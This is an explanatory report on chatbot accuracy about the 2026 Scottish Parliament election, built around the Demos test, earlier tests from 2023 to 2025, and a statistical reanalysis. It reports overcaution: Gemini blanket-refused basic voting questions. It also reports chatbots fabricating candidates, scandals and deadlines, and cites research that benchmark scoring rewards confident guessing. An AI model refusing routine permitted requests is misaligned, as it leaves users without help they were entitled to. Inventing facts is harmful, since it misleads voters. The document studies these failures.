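# The Demos test of AI chatbots before the 2026 Scottish Parliament election

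## The election, the think tank and the five AI services

On 20 May 2026 the British think tank Demos published *Electoral Hallucinations*, a test of how well five free AI services had answered questions about that month's Scottish Parliament election. According to the Local Government Lawyer article *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*, 34.1% of the responses contained at least one factual error. The mistakes it lists include a wrong date for polling day, wrong advice about whether voters must bring ID, a candidate who did not exist and an expenses scandal that never happened.

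### The election of 7 May 2026

The Scottish Parliament makes law for Scotland on areas including health, education, housing, justice and the environment. Voters elect its 129 members (MSPs) using two ballot papers each, as the Electoral Commission's *Your guide to voting in the Scottish Parliament election* (2026) explains. The constituency paper lists candidates for the voter's local area, and each of Scotland's 73 constituencies elects one MSP. On the regional paper, the voter chooses a party or an independent candidate, and each of eight larger regions elects seven MSPs, 56 in all. Voters put one cross on each paper, and a second cross on the same paper spoils it.

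This is the Additional Member System. Each constituency seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, which can produce lopsided results that the regional seats partly correct. To allocate the regional seats, officials divide each party's regional vote by one more than the number of seats it already holds in the region, including constituencies. The party with the highest result gets the next seat, and officials repeat the calculation until all seven are filled. A party that has won nearly all the constituencies therefore starts the regional count at a large disadvantage.

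Anyone aged 16 or over on polling day could vote if they were registered in Scotland and were a UK, Irish or qualifying Commonwealth citizen, or a foreign national (including EU citizens) who had permission to be in the UK or did not need it. British citizens living abroad could not vote. The register had 4,320,981 names when it closed, a record for a Scottish Parliament election according to the Electoral Commission's *More than 4 million voters ready to have their say*.

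Registration ended at midnight on 20 April. Applications for a postal vote had to arrive by 5pm on 21 April, and applications for a proxy vote, where someone else votes on the voter's behalf, by 5pm on 28 April. In an emergency, a voter could apply for a proxy until 5pm on polling day. Polling stations were open from 7am to 10pm, and anyone queuing at 10pm could vote. Demos put its questions to the AI services on 27 March, before all of these dates. If a chatbot gave someone a wrong deadline that day, they could have lost their vote, though they also had more than three weeks to find the right one.

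Voters at polling places did not have to show photo ID for the Scottish Parliament election, but they do for a UK general election, so advice about ID that is correct for one is wrong for the other. This is presumably why North Lanarkshire Council's *Voter ID at elections* carries a special notice on the point. Advice about postal votes can go wrong in a similar way, because an existing postal vote may cover only UK general elections.

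Most constituency boundaries had also changed since the previous Scottish election. In *Boundary review*, a statistical summary from the Scottish Parliament's research service, Waldmann (2025) counted 42 constituencies with new boundaries, three with only a new name and 28 with no change. Of the eight regions, only Mid Scotland and Fife was unchanged. The new map became law late. Boundaries Scotland's *New Scottish Parliament constituency and region boundaries agreed* (2025) is dated 16 October 2025, less than seven months before the vote.

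The Scottish National Party remained the largest party in the Scottish Parliament, with Reform UK and Labour tied for second place. The University of Strathclyde's *Strathclyde academics contribute to major analysis of 2026 Scottish Parliament election* describes the parliament as highly fragmented.

### Demos, the Electoral Commission and Ofcom

Demos is a London non-profit with no official powers. It does research and tries to persuade governments to act on it. The chatbot test is part of its programme on "epistemic security", which concerns the channels that give the public its information and how well they withstand hostile influence. According to the directory entry in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026), Demos set out both to measure how unreliable the services were and to recommend that the government close a gap in regulation. This double role is a good reason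 to look closely at how Demos counted errors, though it doesn't mean the count is wrong.

The Electoral Commission is the independent body that oversees elections and regulates political finance in the UK. It dates from an Act of 2000, has ten commissioners and answers to the UK, Scottish and Welsh parliaments. According to Bosse's briefing for MSPs, *The Electoral Commission and the Scottish Parliament*, local returning officers run the polling stations, count the votes and announce the results, while the Commission gives them guidance and assesses their performance. The Commission also keeps the register of parties, publishes donations and spending, and can take action when it suspects a breach of political finance law.

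The Electoral Commission has very little power over what people say in a campaign. Three months before the vote, Mann (2026) reported in *Could AI misinformation sway the Scottish election?* that the Commission could not regulate campaign material or candidates' statements about each other, and that it passed such matters to the police or other bodies. It can recommend changes in the law and hope that legislators adopt them. After the Demos report, it called for new legal duties on AI companies. Its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, complained at a party conference in October 2026 of having to apply laws from 1983 and 2000 to present-day campaigns. "We were set up originally to deal with money and people," he said, as Ball (2026) reports in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*.

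Rangarajan distinguished between rival claims by candidates, which the Commission does not want to referee, and falsehoods that could damage the running of the election itself, which worry it. One example of the second kind is a deepfake (a fabricated but realistic video or recording) from Ireland's 2025 presidential election, in which a candidate appeared to announce that the vote was cancelled. A chatbot that gives the wrong polling day makes the same kind of error. The Commission's monitoring could not have caught it, because the software scans social media posts, and a chatbot's answer appears only on the user's screen unless the user shares it. In a pilot during the May 2026 elections, the software scanned about three million posts and flagged 147 items. Human reviewers found ten of these seriously misleading and referred them to the platforms or the police.

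Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, covers broadband, telephones, television, radio, the post and the airwaves, according to its *What is Ofcom?* (2010, since updated). It now also enforces the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that puts duties on online services, and can fine companies that breach them. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot and not with each other, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers, and it cannot generate pornography.

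Even if the Act covered a chatbot, it would do little about election errors, because its duties chiefly concern illegal content and the protection of children. A wrong registration deadline will normally be neither illegal nor aimed at a child. An earlier draft of the law also gave Ofcom powers over some "legal but harmful" content, which people expected to include various kinds of misinformation, but ministers removed those powers in late 2022. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which the Act required Ofcom to set up, remarks that asking what Ofcom is doing about online misinformation is much like asking what it is doing about people making mistakes on the internet.

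### How a language model produces an answer

An AI chatbot answers typed questions using a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous quantity of text. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word (strictly, each "token", which may be only part of a word) from the words so far. The system selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This procedure does not include checking a list of facts. The model tends to get a fact right when the training text states it often and consistently, because the correct words are then by far the most probable. When the training text hardly mentions a fact, the model will still produce a name or date of the right general form, but it may be wrong.

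In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

A false statement like this, which a model makes up and presents as fact, is called a *hallucination*. The word is narrower than "error", because a chatbot that repeats an out-of-date web page makes an error without inventing anything. Despite the report's title, the Demos figure counts factual errors of any origin. Usage varies, and Kalai and colleagues apply the word to plausible falsehoods in general, but they mention a common alternative that limits it to output with no basis in the training text or the user's question.

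Their explanation of why hallucinations occur starts from an easier task than writing. Suppose a model only had to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that could reliably write valid statements could be used for the sorting too, so a model that sorts badly must also write badly. In symbols,

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the share of the model's output that is false and err_iiv ("is it valid") is its rate of sorting mistakes. V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, so the fraction |V|/|E| is tiny for something like a birthday, with one right answer and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text, and it is usually small after the first stage of training. So the false output comes to roughly twice the sorting mistakes, or more. For facts that follow no pattern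 there is an even simpler rule of thumb: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from that stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. All this assumes training text without a single mistake in it. Real text is worse.

A model could avoid the problem by answering "I don't know", and developers try to teach this in a second stage of training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who tune their models to score well on such tests end up with models that guess.

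*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this account as one of three. Another is a mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. This is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' point that a model which only ever replied "I don't know" would make no errors, because Xu's definition counts a refusal as a failure to match the truth. The third is that models hallucinate because they are trained on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The SHS paper also cites evidence that larger models have fairly good internal signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so there is some room for improvement whichever account is right.

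A model's information about an election can also be out of date, because every model has a *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends. A model with a cutoff in the summer of 2025 would have no record that the new Scottish constituencies became law that October. It might describe the old ones, or perhaps an earlier proposal, without any sign of the error.

The usual remedy is *web search*, in which the chatbot looks up current pages before it answers. Popular Science's *Goodbye Google?* describes how ChatGPT's version sifts through what it finds and summarises it. Without search, the answer would rest on training data. Search helps only if the chatbot uses it, finds a page about the right election and summarises that page accurately. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also applies to models with search.

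### The five services

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are general chatbots, used for anything from homework to computer code. ChatGPT is made by the American company OpenAI, whose *ChatGPT Search* explains that search is open to free users, even when they have not logged in. ChatGPT searches automatically if a question might benefit from it, and users can also request a search. It rewrites the question into one or more search queries and may take into account the user's rough location, which it estimates from their IP address. Anyone testing the service has to allow for the fact that ChatGPT could search the web for a question about voting on one occasion but not the next, and that a person in Glasgow may get a different answer from a person in London.

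Gemini is the name of both Google's chatbot and the family of models behind it. Grok, made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is available as a separate app and inside the social network X. The distinction between the app and the X version has had legal consequences. According to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, Ofcom decided in February 2026 not to investigate xAI, which provides the separate app, under the Online Safety Act, but continued to investigate X.

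Google AI Overviews is an AI-written summary that Google Search places above its links when Google's systems judge that one would be useful. It is not a chatbot in the ordinary sense, and a user who typed a search may not have wanted an AI answer. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says that the feature cannot be turned off, although a filter applied after the search will show links alone. The feature uses a version of Gemini adapted for search, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s AI Overviews gets things wrong*, and Google has tied it to the system that ranks web pages. In its 2024 post *AI Overviews*, Google said that this connection sets the feature apart from chatbots and that it was built to show only information that top web results support. But Google also warns on its help page that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

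Unlike the other four services, Replika is a companion chatbot, sold for conversation and company rather than for looking things up. Its users can still ask it how to vote. But an overall error rate for a search summary, three general chatbots and a companion chatbot depends a good deal on which products were included, so the figures for each service are more informative than the average.

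## Tests of chatbots in elections from 2023 to 2025

Researchers had been asking chatbots about elections for more than two and a half years before Demos did. Their results also depended heavily on which chatbot they tested and whether it answered.

### Early tests and the companies' promises

*Generative AI and elections* (2023) reported an early test of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot (soon renamed Copilot) that combined OpenAI's GPT-4 model with the Bing search engine. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European groups that investigate algorithms, examined its answers to questions about the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse, all held in October 2023. Academics and journalists helped them write the questions. Between 21 August and 2 October, automated browsers with Swiss and German internet addresses put the questions to the chatbot. Microsoft's barriers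 against automated access reduced the number of usable questions from 3,515 to 867. These produced 5,759 answers, and thirteen people classified 1,374 of them.

About three in ten of Bing Chat's answers contained a factual error, about as many were entirely accurate, and 39% were evasive. An answer counted as evasive if the chatbot refused to answer, changed the subject, or warned that its information might be incomplete. About half of the non-evasive answers were wrong. Bing Chat frequently named Volker Bouffier as the Christian Democrats' lead candidate in Hesse, though he had retired from politics more than a year earlier. It also made up corruption allegations against candidates. In English, 52% of the answers were entirely accurate, compared with 28% in German and 19% in French, so the chatbot was less accurate in the languages most voters in Germany and Switzerland speak.

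The error rate stayed the same as polling day approached, although more information about the elections was appearing online. When the researchers told Microsoft about some of the errors, it promised to address them and advised people to use the chatbot's "Precise" setting for sensitive topics. The default remained "Balanced", and a repeat test a month later found little change.

On 25 January 2024, more than 40 American election officials and AI experts met in New York to judge AI models' answers. They typed 26 questions into a tool that sent each one to five models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports that most of the raters on the relevant team judged the answer inaccurate in 51% of the 130 cases and harmful in 40%. GPT-4 did best,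 with about one answer in five rated inaccurate, compared with nearly half for Claude and more than 60% for the other three. Each model answered only 26 questions, so GPT-4's rate represents about five inaccurate answers.

All five models gave inaccurate answers about how to register in Nevada. The state lets people register on polling day, but four of the models gave a deadline weeks earlier. Nevada's secretary of state, who took part in the test, said that anyone who consulted the models close to the election would have concluded it was too late to vote.

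Meta called the test "meaningless". The tool used the companies' APIs, the interfaces through which software developers connect to a model, while the public would use a finished product such as Meta AI. Meta said it had put the same questions to Meta AI, which mostly directed users to state election authorities. The objection is fair if the figures are read as error rates for consumer chatbots. But developers build public apps on these interfaces, so voters could be using the same models without knowing it.

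The objection also matters for companies' promises at the time. OpenAI had promised in January to direct people with questions about voting to CanIVote.org, yet none of the GPT-4 answers mentioned the site. In February Anthropic announced a pop-up that would send Claude's American users to TurboVote, a non-partisan voting site. The pop-up would not work through the API, so this kind of safeguard protects only people who use the company's own app. That month large technology companies also signed a pact to take "reasonable precautions" against deceptive AI-generated election material. *‘The chatbots are not ready for primetime’* (Burke, 2024) described the pact as largely symbolic.

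### Refusing or answering wrongly

In December 2023, Google announced in *How we’re approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* that it would limit the election questions answered by Bard, as Gemini was then called, and by an early version of AI search. The restrictions had reached the United States and India by March 2024, as Field reported in *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*. They were broad enough that when Tech Monitor asked Gemini how to register to vote in the UK, it replied that it was still learning how to answer and suggested trying Google Search.

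The restrictions were also inconsistent at first. For *Are Chatbots misinforming us about the European Elections?* (2024), published on 11 April, the Berlin organisation Democracy Reporting International asked four chatbots ten questions about that June's European Parliament elections. It asked each question in ten languages, so each chatbot gave 100 responses. Gemini refused 34 times and Copilot never refused, but each gave 27 answers that were wrong or partly wrong. ChatGPT-4 gave 20 such answers and the older ChatGPT-3.5 gave 21. Gemini refused every question in Spanish but answered most of them in the other nine languages, and in four languages it gave the wrong election day. Three of the four chatbots explained how to vote by post in Portugal, where voters could not do so. The marking was lenient, because a vague answer passed if it contained nothing inaccurate.

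Google responded to these results by promising tighter restrictions. On 22 and 24 May 2024 the researchers repeated the five questions about electoral procedure, again in ten languages, and replaced ChatGPT-3.5 with the new GPT-4o. The counts come from Democracy Reporting International's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation*, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

| Chatbot, May 2024 | Answers to 50 questions | Wrong or partly wrong | Share of questions | Share of answers |
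|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Copilot | 30 | 11 | 22% | 37% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 49 | 14 | 28% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 12 | 24% | 24% |

Of the three chatbots that gave any answers, Copilot had the fewest errors per question asked but the most per answer given, so comparisons of error rates need to state which measure they use. In April, Copilot had answered all 50 of these questions and got 21 (42%) wrong or partly wrong, so most of its improvement came from refusing to answer.

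Democracy Reporting International preferred Gemini's approach, arguing that a voter who gets no answer will look elsewhere, while one who gets a partly wrong answer may rely on it. It also said that a company that knowingly leaves such errors in place is spreading disinformation, though that word usually implies an intention to deceive. The argument for refusing is good when a question has an official answer that is easy to find. It is weaker if the voter gives up after the refusal, or follows the advice to search and lands on a bad page. None of these tests tracked what users did next.

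By the time of the UK general election on 4 July 2024, Gemini was refusing most questions about British politics too. Between 24 June and 3 July the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, put 100 questions to Gemini, ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. Its paper *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* lists 45 questions about procedure and basic facts, 48 about claims that fact-checkers had examined and seven about policy. Gemini answered ten of the 100. Two of those answers were wrong and another was partly correct, so the filter did not limit Gemini to questions it could answer reliably.

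ChatGPT-4o was correct 78% of the time and Perplexity 83%. These results are better than those of the earlier tests, but the researchers marked an answer correct if its main point was right, even if it contained a smaller mistake. The Bing Chat test counted any factual error, and neither score could have been higher under that rule. ChatGPT-4o named Humza Yousaf as leader of the Scottish National Party, although John Swinney had replaced him in May. Perplexity gave only one correct name when asked for the candidates in Blaenau Gwent and Rhymney, a new Welsh constituency. Changes to constituencies in Scotland caused a similar difficulty two years later.

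Blocking election questions consistently also proved difficult. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) tested Copilot in ten languages around the European and American elections of 2024. It blocked 93% of questions about the European election in English but only 23% in Greek. Three months later the English rate had dropped to about 30%, which the researchers learned only because they happened to repeat the test. Gemini answered 2% of their questions. The researchers favoured strict and consistent blocking on elections unless companies could offer another effective safeguard.

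AlgorithmWatch ran a much larger test in Germany before the September 2024 state elections in Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg, collecting 598,717 responses to 817 questions. The test compared what a model produced with what its users could see. AlgorithmWatch could automate questions to the Copilot chatbot itself, but had to use APIs for the Google and OpenAI models. According to its report, *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, Gemini's answers were inaccurate 45% of the time before the first two elections and 60% before the third. GPT-3.5 was inaccurate about 30% of the time and GPT-4o about 14%. The models repeatedly filled gaps with guesses, for example by inventing names for a new party, Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, or by merging several people who shared a candidate's name.

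According to AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections*, Google replied that people normally used Gemini through its app or website and that it could not reproduce the answers there. AlgorithmWatch agreed that the chatbot was extremely effective at blocking these questions. The block thus kept ordinary users away from a very unreliable source of election information but did not improve it. If Google removed the block, the reliability of the answers users got would depend on how much the model had improved in the meantime.

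Microsoft changed its product after hearing from AlgorithmWatch. Copilot blocked about 35% of the questions in August 2024 and about 80% by the end of the test. The block worked well for questions about procedure but let through as many as 98% of questions on some topics about parties and candidates. A manual check suggested that 5 to 10% of the answers Copilot gave contained clear factual errors. This was a much lower rate than Bing Chat's a year earlier, though the two sets of questions differed.

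### Advice on which party to choose

The tests described so far mostly used questions with a right answer. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined how chatbots respond when voters ask which party to vote for. It compared four chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online tools that match users' opinions to parties' positions. Its *AP warns* (2025), published a week before the parliamentary election of 29 October, reported that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%.

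The 56% alone would not prove much, because these had been the two most successful parties at the previous election. De León, Votta and colleagues explain a more serious finding in a University of Amsterdam post: the chatbots hardly ever recommended some of the other parties, including the Christian Democratic CDA, even to a voter whose positions matched the party's perfectly. A count of factual errors would miss this problem, because an answer can get every date and name right and still fail the voter in this way.

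The authority described the bias as clear but not deliberate, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that works on elections. It told voters not to use chatbots for this purpose and called on the companies to prevent it, the Dutch magazine Security Management reported. In a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens by de León and colleagues, one in ten said they were likely to ask an AI tool for advice on parties, candidates or election issues, as did 17.2% of those aged 18 to 34.

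A single vote almost never changes an election, so most people have little personal reason to spend hours studying party programmes. A good chatbot adviser could spare them the work. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) examines this possibility, using the recorded opinions of 6,022 German voters to test whether Gemini 3 Flash, a later Google model, can match people with suitable parties. It also notes that, unlike the older tools, the chatbot does not use a method that anyone can inspect.

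### Gemini starts answering again

In August 2024 Google extended its election restrictions to AI Overviews and several other products ahead of the US presidential election. Google said that people relied on it for current information about candidates, voting and results, and that the technology could make mistakes as news broke. The restrictions on Gemini outlasted that election. In *Google still limits how Gemini answers political questions* (4 March 2025), TechCrunch found that Gemini still avoided questions about elections and political figures after OpenAI and Anthropic had adjusted their models to handle them. When Gemini did answer a question about who the US president and vice president were, it first gave outdated information. Android Authority complained that refusing basic political questions was too restrictive.

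Yet Gemini answered Demos's questions about the Scottish election on 27 March 2026. Google must have lifted or narrowed the restriction, at least for that election, in the year or so after the TechCrunch test. Pressure from competitors whose chatbots did answer is a plausible reason. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) argued that models can help the democratic process if they answer such questions accurately and impartially.

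By September 2026 Google was presenting election answers as a service to voters. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026), the company's vice president for trust and safety, described new tools in Gemini and AI Overviews that would give Americans polling locations and registration deadlines from state and local government data. Richardson did not mention the earlier restrictions.

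## The Demos test of 27 March 2026: method, results and objections

Demos ran its test on one day, Friday 27 March 2026, just under six weeks before the vote. It tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Replika, and also AI Overviews. Robinson (2026), in *A Scottish Post*, reports that Demos asked each service 75 questions about three real Scottish constituencies. Some were practical, such as when the election was and what voters had to bring. Others were about who was standing or what scandals surrounded a candidate.

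It made sense to test the free versions, because few people will pay for a chatbot to find out when to vote. But three constituencies out of 73 is a small sample. A chatbot has less information to draw on for a seat with little-known candidates, which may get a few paragraphs in a local paper, than for a party leader's seat, which gets national coverage. More than half the constituencies also had new boundaries. A different three could have produced a noticeably higher or lower error rate.

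### How Demos marked the answers

Demos classed 55.6% of the responses as entirely accurate, 25.3% as partly accurate but with errors, and 8.75% as entirely inaccurate. The headline figure of 34.1% is the sum of the last two groups.

Under this strict rule, a response that gives the right polling day, opening hours and ID advice but the wrong registration deadline counts as an error. That is reasonable for a voter who needed the deadline, but the rule also treats a minor slip in a candidate's biography the same as a wrong polling day. About three-quarters of the responses with errors were partly accurate. In its test before the 2024 general election, the Reuters Institute accepted an answer if its main point was right. Under that rule, the Demos error rate would have been between 8.75% and 34.1%, depending on how many of the partly accurate answers got the main point right.

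Counting the responses that contain an error also penalises chatbots that write longer answers. Suppose that each factual statement a chatbot makes has a 3% chance of being wrong, whatever else is in the answer. A response with four such statements will contain an error about 11% of the time, and one with ten will contain an error about 26% of the time, even though each statement is equally reliable. Some of the difference between two services may therefore come from how much they write, although a voter who reads the longer answers still sees the extra errors.

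### Working back to the number of answers

Robinson reports errors in 56.4% of Replika's responses, 46.2% of ChatGPT's, 21.8% of Gemini's and 8.97% of Grok's. These percentages don't fit 75 responses per chatbot. Grok's 8.97%, for example, falls between six errors in 75 (8%) and seven (9.33%). The smallest number of responses that can give 8.97% is 78, with seven errors. The other three percentages also fit 78 responses, with 44 errors for Replika, 36 for ChatGPT and 17 for Gemini.

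The same method gives the overall total. Four chatbots with 78 responses each make 312, and AI Overviews could have added up to 78 more. Within that range, only a total of 320 matches all the overall percentages: 178 entirely accurate responses, 81 partly accurate, 28 entirely inaccurate and 33 others. That leaves eight responses for AI Overviews, which is consistent with its having answered only about 11% of the prompts. The four chatbots gave 104 of the 109 responses with errors, so AI Overviews must have given the other five.

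The counts in this table are calculated this way from the published percentages. The ranges in the last column are calculated by a method explained below.

| Service | Responses | With errors | Error rate | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 78 | 44 | 56.4% | 45–67% |
| ChatGPT | 78 | 36 | 46.2% | 36–57% |
| Gemini | 78 | 17 | 21.8% | 14–32% |
| Grok | 78 | 7 | 8.97% | 4–17% |
| AI Overviews | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 31–86% |
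| All five | 320 | 109 | 34.1% | – |

It is unclear why there are 78 responses to 75 questions. One extra question about each of the three constituencies would explain the difference, as would three questions asked twice. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

AI Overviews has the worst error rate in the table, but eight responses are too few to support a ranking. Its position also depends on whether errors are counted against responses or against all searches. Five errors in 75 or 78 searches is 6–7%, which is lower than Grok's rate. Copilot's results before the 2024 European elections also depended on this choice. A voter who got no AI Overview would still have seen the ordinary search results. Google may have been restricting the feature on election topics, as it did in the United States in 2024, or its systems may have rated a summary as unhelpful.

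### The answers that were neither right nor wrong

The other 33 responses, about 10% of the total, were neither fully accurate nor marked as containing an error. They were probably refusals or replies too vague to check, like the evasive answers in the 2023 test of Bing Chat.

Some readers have counted these responses as errors. *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation*, a blog post about the results, states that 44.4% of responses were at least partly wrong. The correct figure is 34.1%. The post's figure covers all responses except the 55.6% that were entirely accurate, so it includes the 10% in which Demos found no factual error. ChatGPT's error rate of 46.2% was 12 percentage points above the average, but the post compares it with 44.4%, which makes ChatGPT look about average.

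If the 33 responses were all refusals or evasions, they could arguably be left out because they gave the voter no information. The error rate among the remaining 287 would then be 38%. That is a better estimate of how often an actual answer is flawed, while 34.1% is a better estimate of how often a voter who asks a question gets a flawed answer.

### What the average leaves out

Each of the four chatbots has almost a quarter of the weight in the overall error rate, and AI Overviews has about a fortieth, regardless of how many voters use each service. Removing Replika lowers the rate from 34% to 27%. Removing AI Overviews as well leaves the three general chatbots, which have a combined rate of 26% (60 errors in 234 responses).

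The error rate of about a third applies to the particular set of products tested. For someone choosing at random among ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the rate was closer to a quarter. Few people choose at random, though, and the rate was nearly a half for someone who always uses ChatGPT and about one in eleven for someone who always uses Grok. These comparisons assume that the products really differ and that the spread wasn't due to chance on the day.

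### How much chance could explain

With 78 responses, a single answer moves a chatbot's error rate by 1.3 percentage points, so the second decimal place in Grok's 8.97% has no practical meaning. To get a rough idea of the uncertainty, one can treat the questions as a random sample of those a voter might have asked. For an error rate p in n responses, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the range as

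(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% range. If someone repeated such a test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the chatbot's true error rate. For ChatGPT the formula gives 36% to 57%, and for Grok 4% to 17%.

These ranges are too narrow because the formula assumes that the responses are independent. Demos asked about three constituencies. If it asked the same questions about each one, a chatbot that misunderstood the voter ID rules would probably have made the same mistake three times, and that one misunderstanding would count as three errors. In its 2024 German test, AlgorithmWatch found that problems often seemed to recur and were not "one-off" mistakes.

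Statisticians correct for this by reducing the sample size. If the questions come in groups of three, and ρ measures how closely the results within a group agree (0 for no connection, 1 for complete agreement), the 78 responses are worth only

78 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5 that is 39. At ρ = 1 it is 26, and the range for ChatGPT widens to 29–65% and for Grok to 3–26%. The true value of ρ must lie somewhere in between, since questions about local candidates have different answers in each constituency while questions about polling day do not.

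Even in the worst case, the ranges for ChatGPT and Grok don't overlap, so ChatGPT almost certainly did worse than Grok on questions like these. Other parts of the ranking are less certain. Replika made eight more errors than ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini made ten more than Grok. Two equally reliable chatbots would differ by at least that much about 3% of the time if all the responses were independent, but about 20% of the time in the worst case.

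All of this accounts only for chance in the choice of questions. A chatbot may also answer the same question differently on different occasions, because it selects its words partly at random. Much of that variation will cancel out over 78 responses, unless something affected the whole service on 27 March, such as a new version or a fault in its web search. A test on one day cannot detect this.

### Candidates before the close of nominations

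The test's date matters most for questions about who was standing. Nominations for the 2021 Scottish Parliament election closed 36 days before polling day. The same interval in 2026 would put the deadline on 1 April, five days after the test, so on 27 March there was very probably no final official list of candidates for a chatbot to find or for Demos to check its answers against.

Parties announce most of their candidates months ahead, so a chatbot could still have given a useful answer. The best reply would have named those already announced and warned that others might join them. It would be unfair to mark a chatbot wrong for leaving out someone who submitted their papers on 31 March, or for naming an announced candidate who later withdrew. Demos could have avoided both problems by marking the answers against what was publicly known on the day of the test.

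The early date does not excuse the invented candidate, who was never on any list. It also has no bearing on questions about polling day or voter ID, whose answers were already settled. But a substantial share of the questions may have concerned candidates, and for those a test in the second half of April would have been fairer. It is hard to guess whether the results would have been better. Official lists would have been online by then, but that had not helped Bing Chat before the Swiss and German elections of 2023.

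### What OpenAI and Replika objected

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect typical use of ChatGPT, that Demos had apparently used an old version, and that web search was available.

Asking when an election is, or who is standing, seems a typical use of a chatbot. People tend to ask less methodically than a researcher, with a few questions in one conversation and a follow-up when something looks odd. A follow-up might bring out a correction or further errors, but a voter who has no reason to doubt the first answer will not ask one. A question about a candidate's scandals is more open to criticism, because it suggests that there are some. Voters do ask leading questions, but a test with many of them would overstate how often a chatbot makes things up without being led.

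The strength of the complaint about the old version depends on how the testers came to use it. Free users mostly get whichever version OpenAI provides. If that was an old one on 27 March, the testers were right to test it, and the objection is only that paying customers had something better. If the testers selected an outdated model themselves, the 46.2% would be weak evidence of what the public was getting. OpenAI could tell from its records which version free users had that day.

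Web search could make a large difference to questions like these, but its availability is a weak defence. ChatGPT is supposed to search automatically when that would help, as it plainly would for a question about an election a few weeks away. If ChatGPT didn't search, it failed to use the tool that OpenAI points to, and an ordinary user would also have received an answer produced without a search. If it did search, it made the errors anyway. The objection would count against Demos only if the testers had switched search off. The responses would help to settle this, because ChatGPT normally shows links when it has searched.

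If OpenAI's objections are right in every respect, and a current version of ChatGPT with search would have made only seven errors, as Grok did, the total would fall from 109 to 80 and the overall error rate from 34.1% to 25%. ChatGPT's result would be much better, but the overall result would still be bad.

Replika objected that its product is not meant for factual questions. This is a good argument against averaging its results with those of general chatbots, but a weaker defence of its answers, because a product not designed for practical questions could say so and direct users to an official site. Replika's 44 responses with errors show that it very often went on to answer anyway.

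Accepting both companies' objections in full, by removing Replika and giving ChatGPT the same score as Grok, would leave 36 errors in 242 responses, or 15%. Demos's headline figure would then be less than half as large, but its finding that free AI services were unreliable on this election would still hold.

### Full Fact's test and the same argument again

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also had this argument in 2026. In February it began asking chatbots about claims that it was about to debunk. Before each article appeared, a reporter wrote a neutral question of the sort a reader might ask and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models. Full Fact repeated the question after publication to see whether the article had changed the answers. In August it reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

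Most errors concerned pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight as real. A few errors were closer to electoral politics. Grok and a Gemini model mistook a Green Party candidate's campaign video in Bengali for a victory celebration, and Grok wrongly denied that Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales.

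Full Fact reported the errors without the total number of answers, so its figure cannot be converted into an error rate and compared with the one from Demos. Its list does allow a comparison between models. Of the 33 entries for errors made before publication, 23 involve Grok and nine involve ChatGPT. In the Demos test, by contrast, Grok had the fewest errors of the four chatbots and ChatGPT had five times as many.

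The two tests involved very different tasks. Demos asked about an election, where official pages and news reports supply most of the answers. Full Fact asked about false claims in circulation, often before anyone had published a correction, and many of its questions depended on identifying an image. A chatbot that summarises established information well may still be easy to fool with a fake picture. The tests also used different chatbot versions and means of access. Grok's 8.97% is therefore evidence about its answers on the Scottish election, but a poor basis for trusting it on political information in general.

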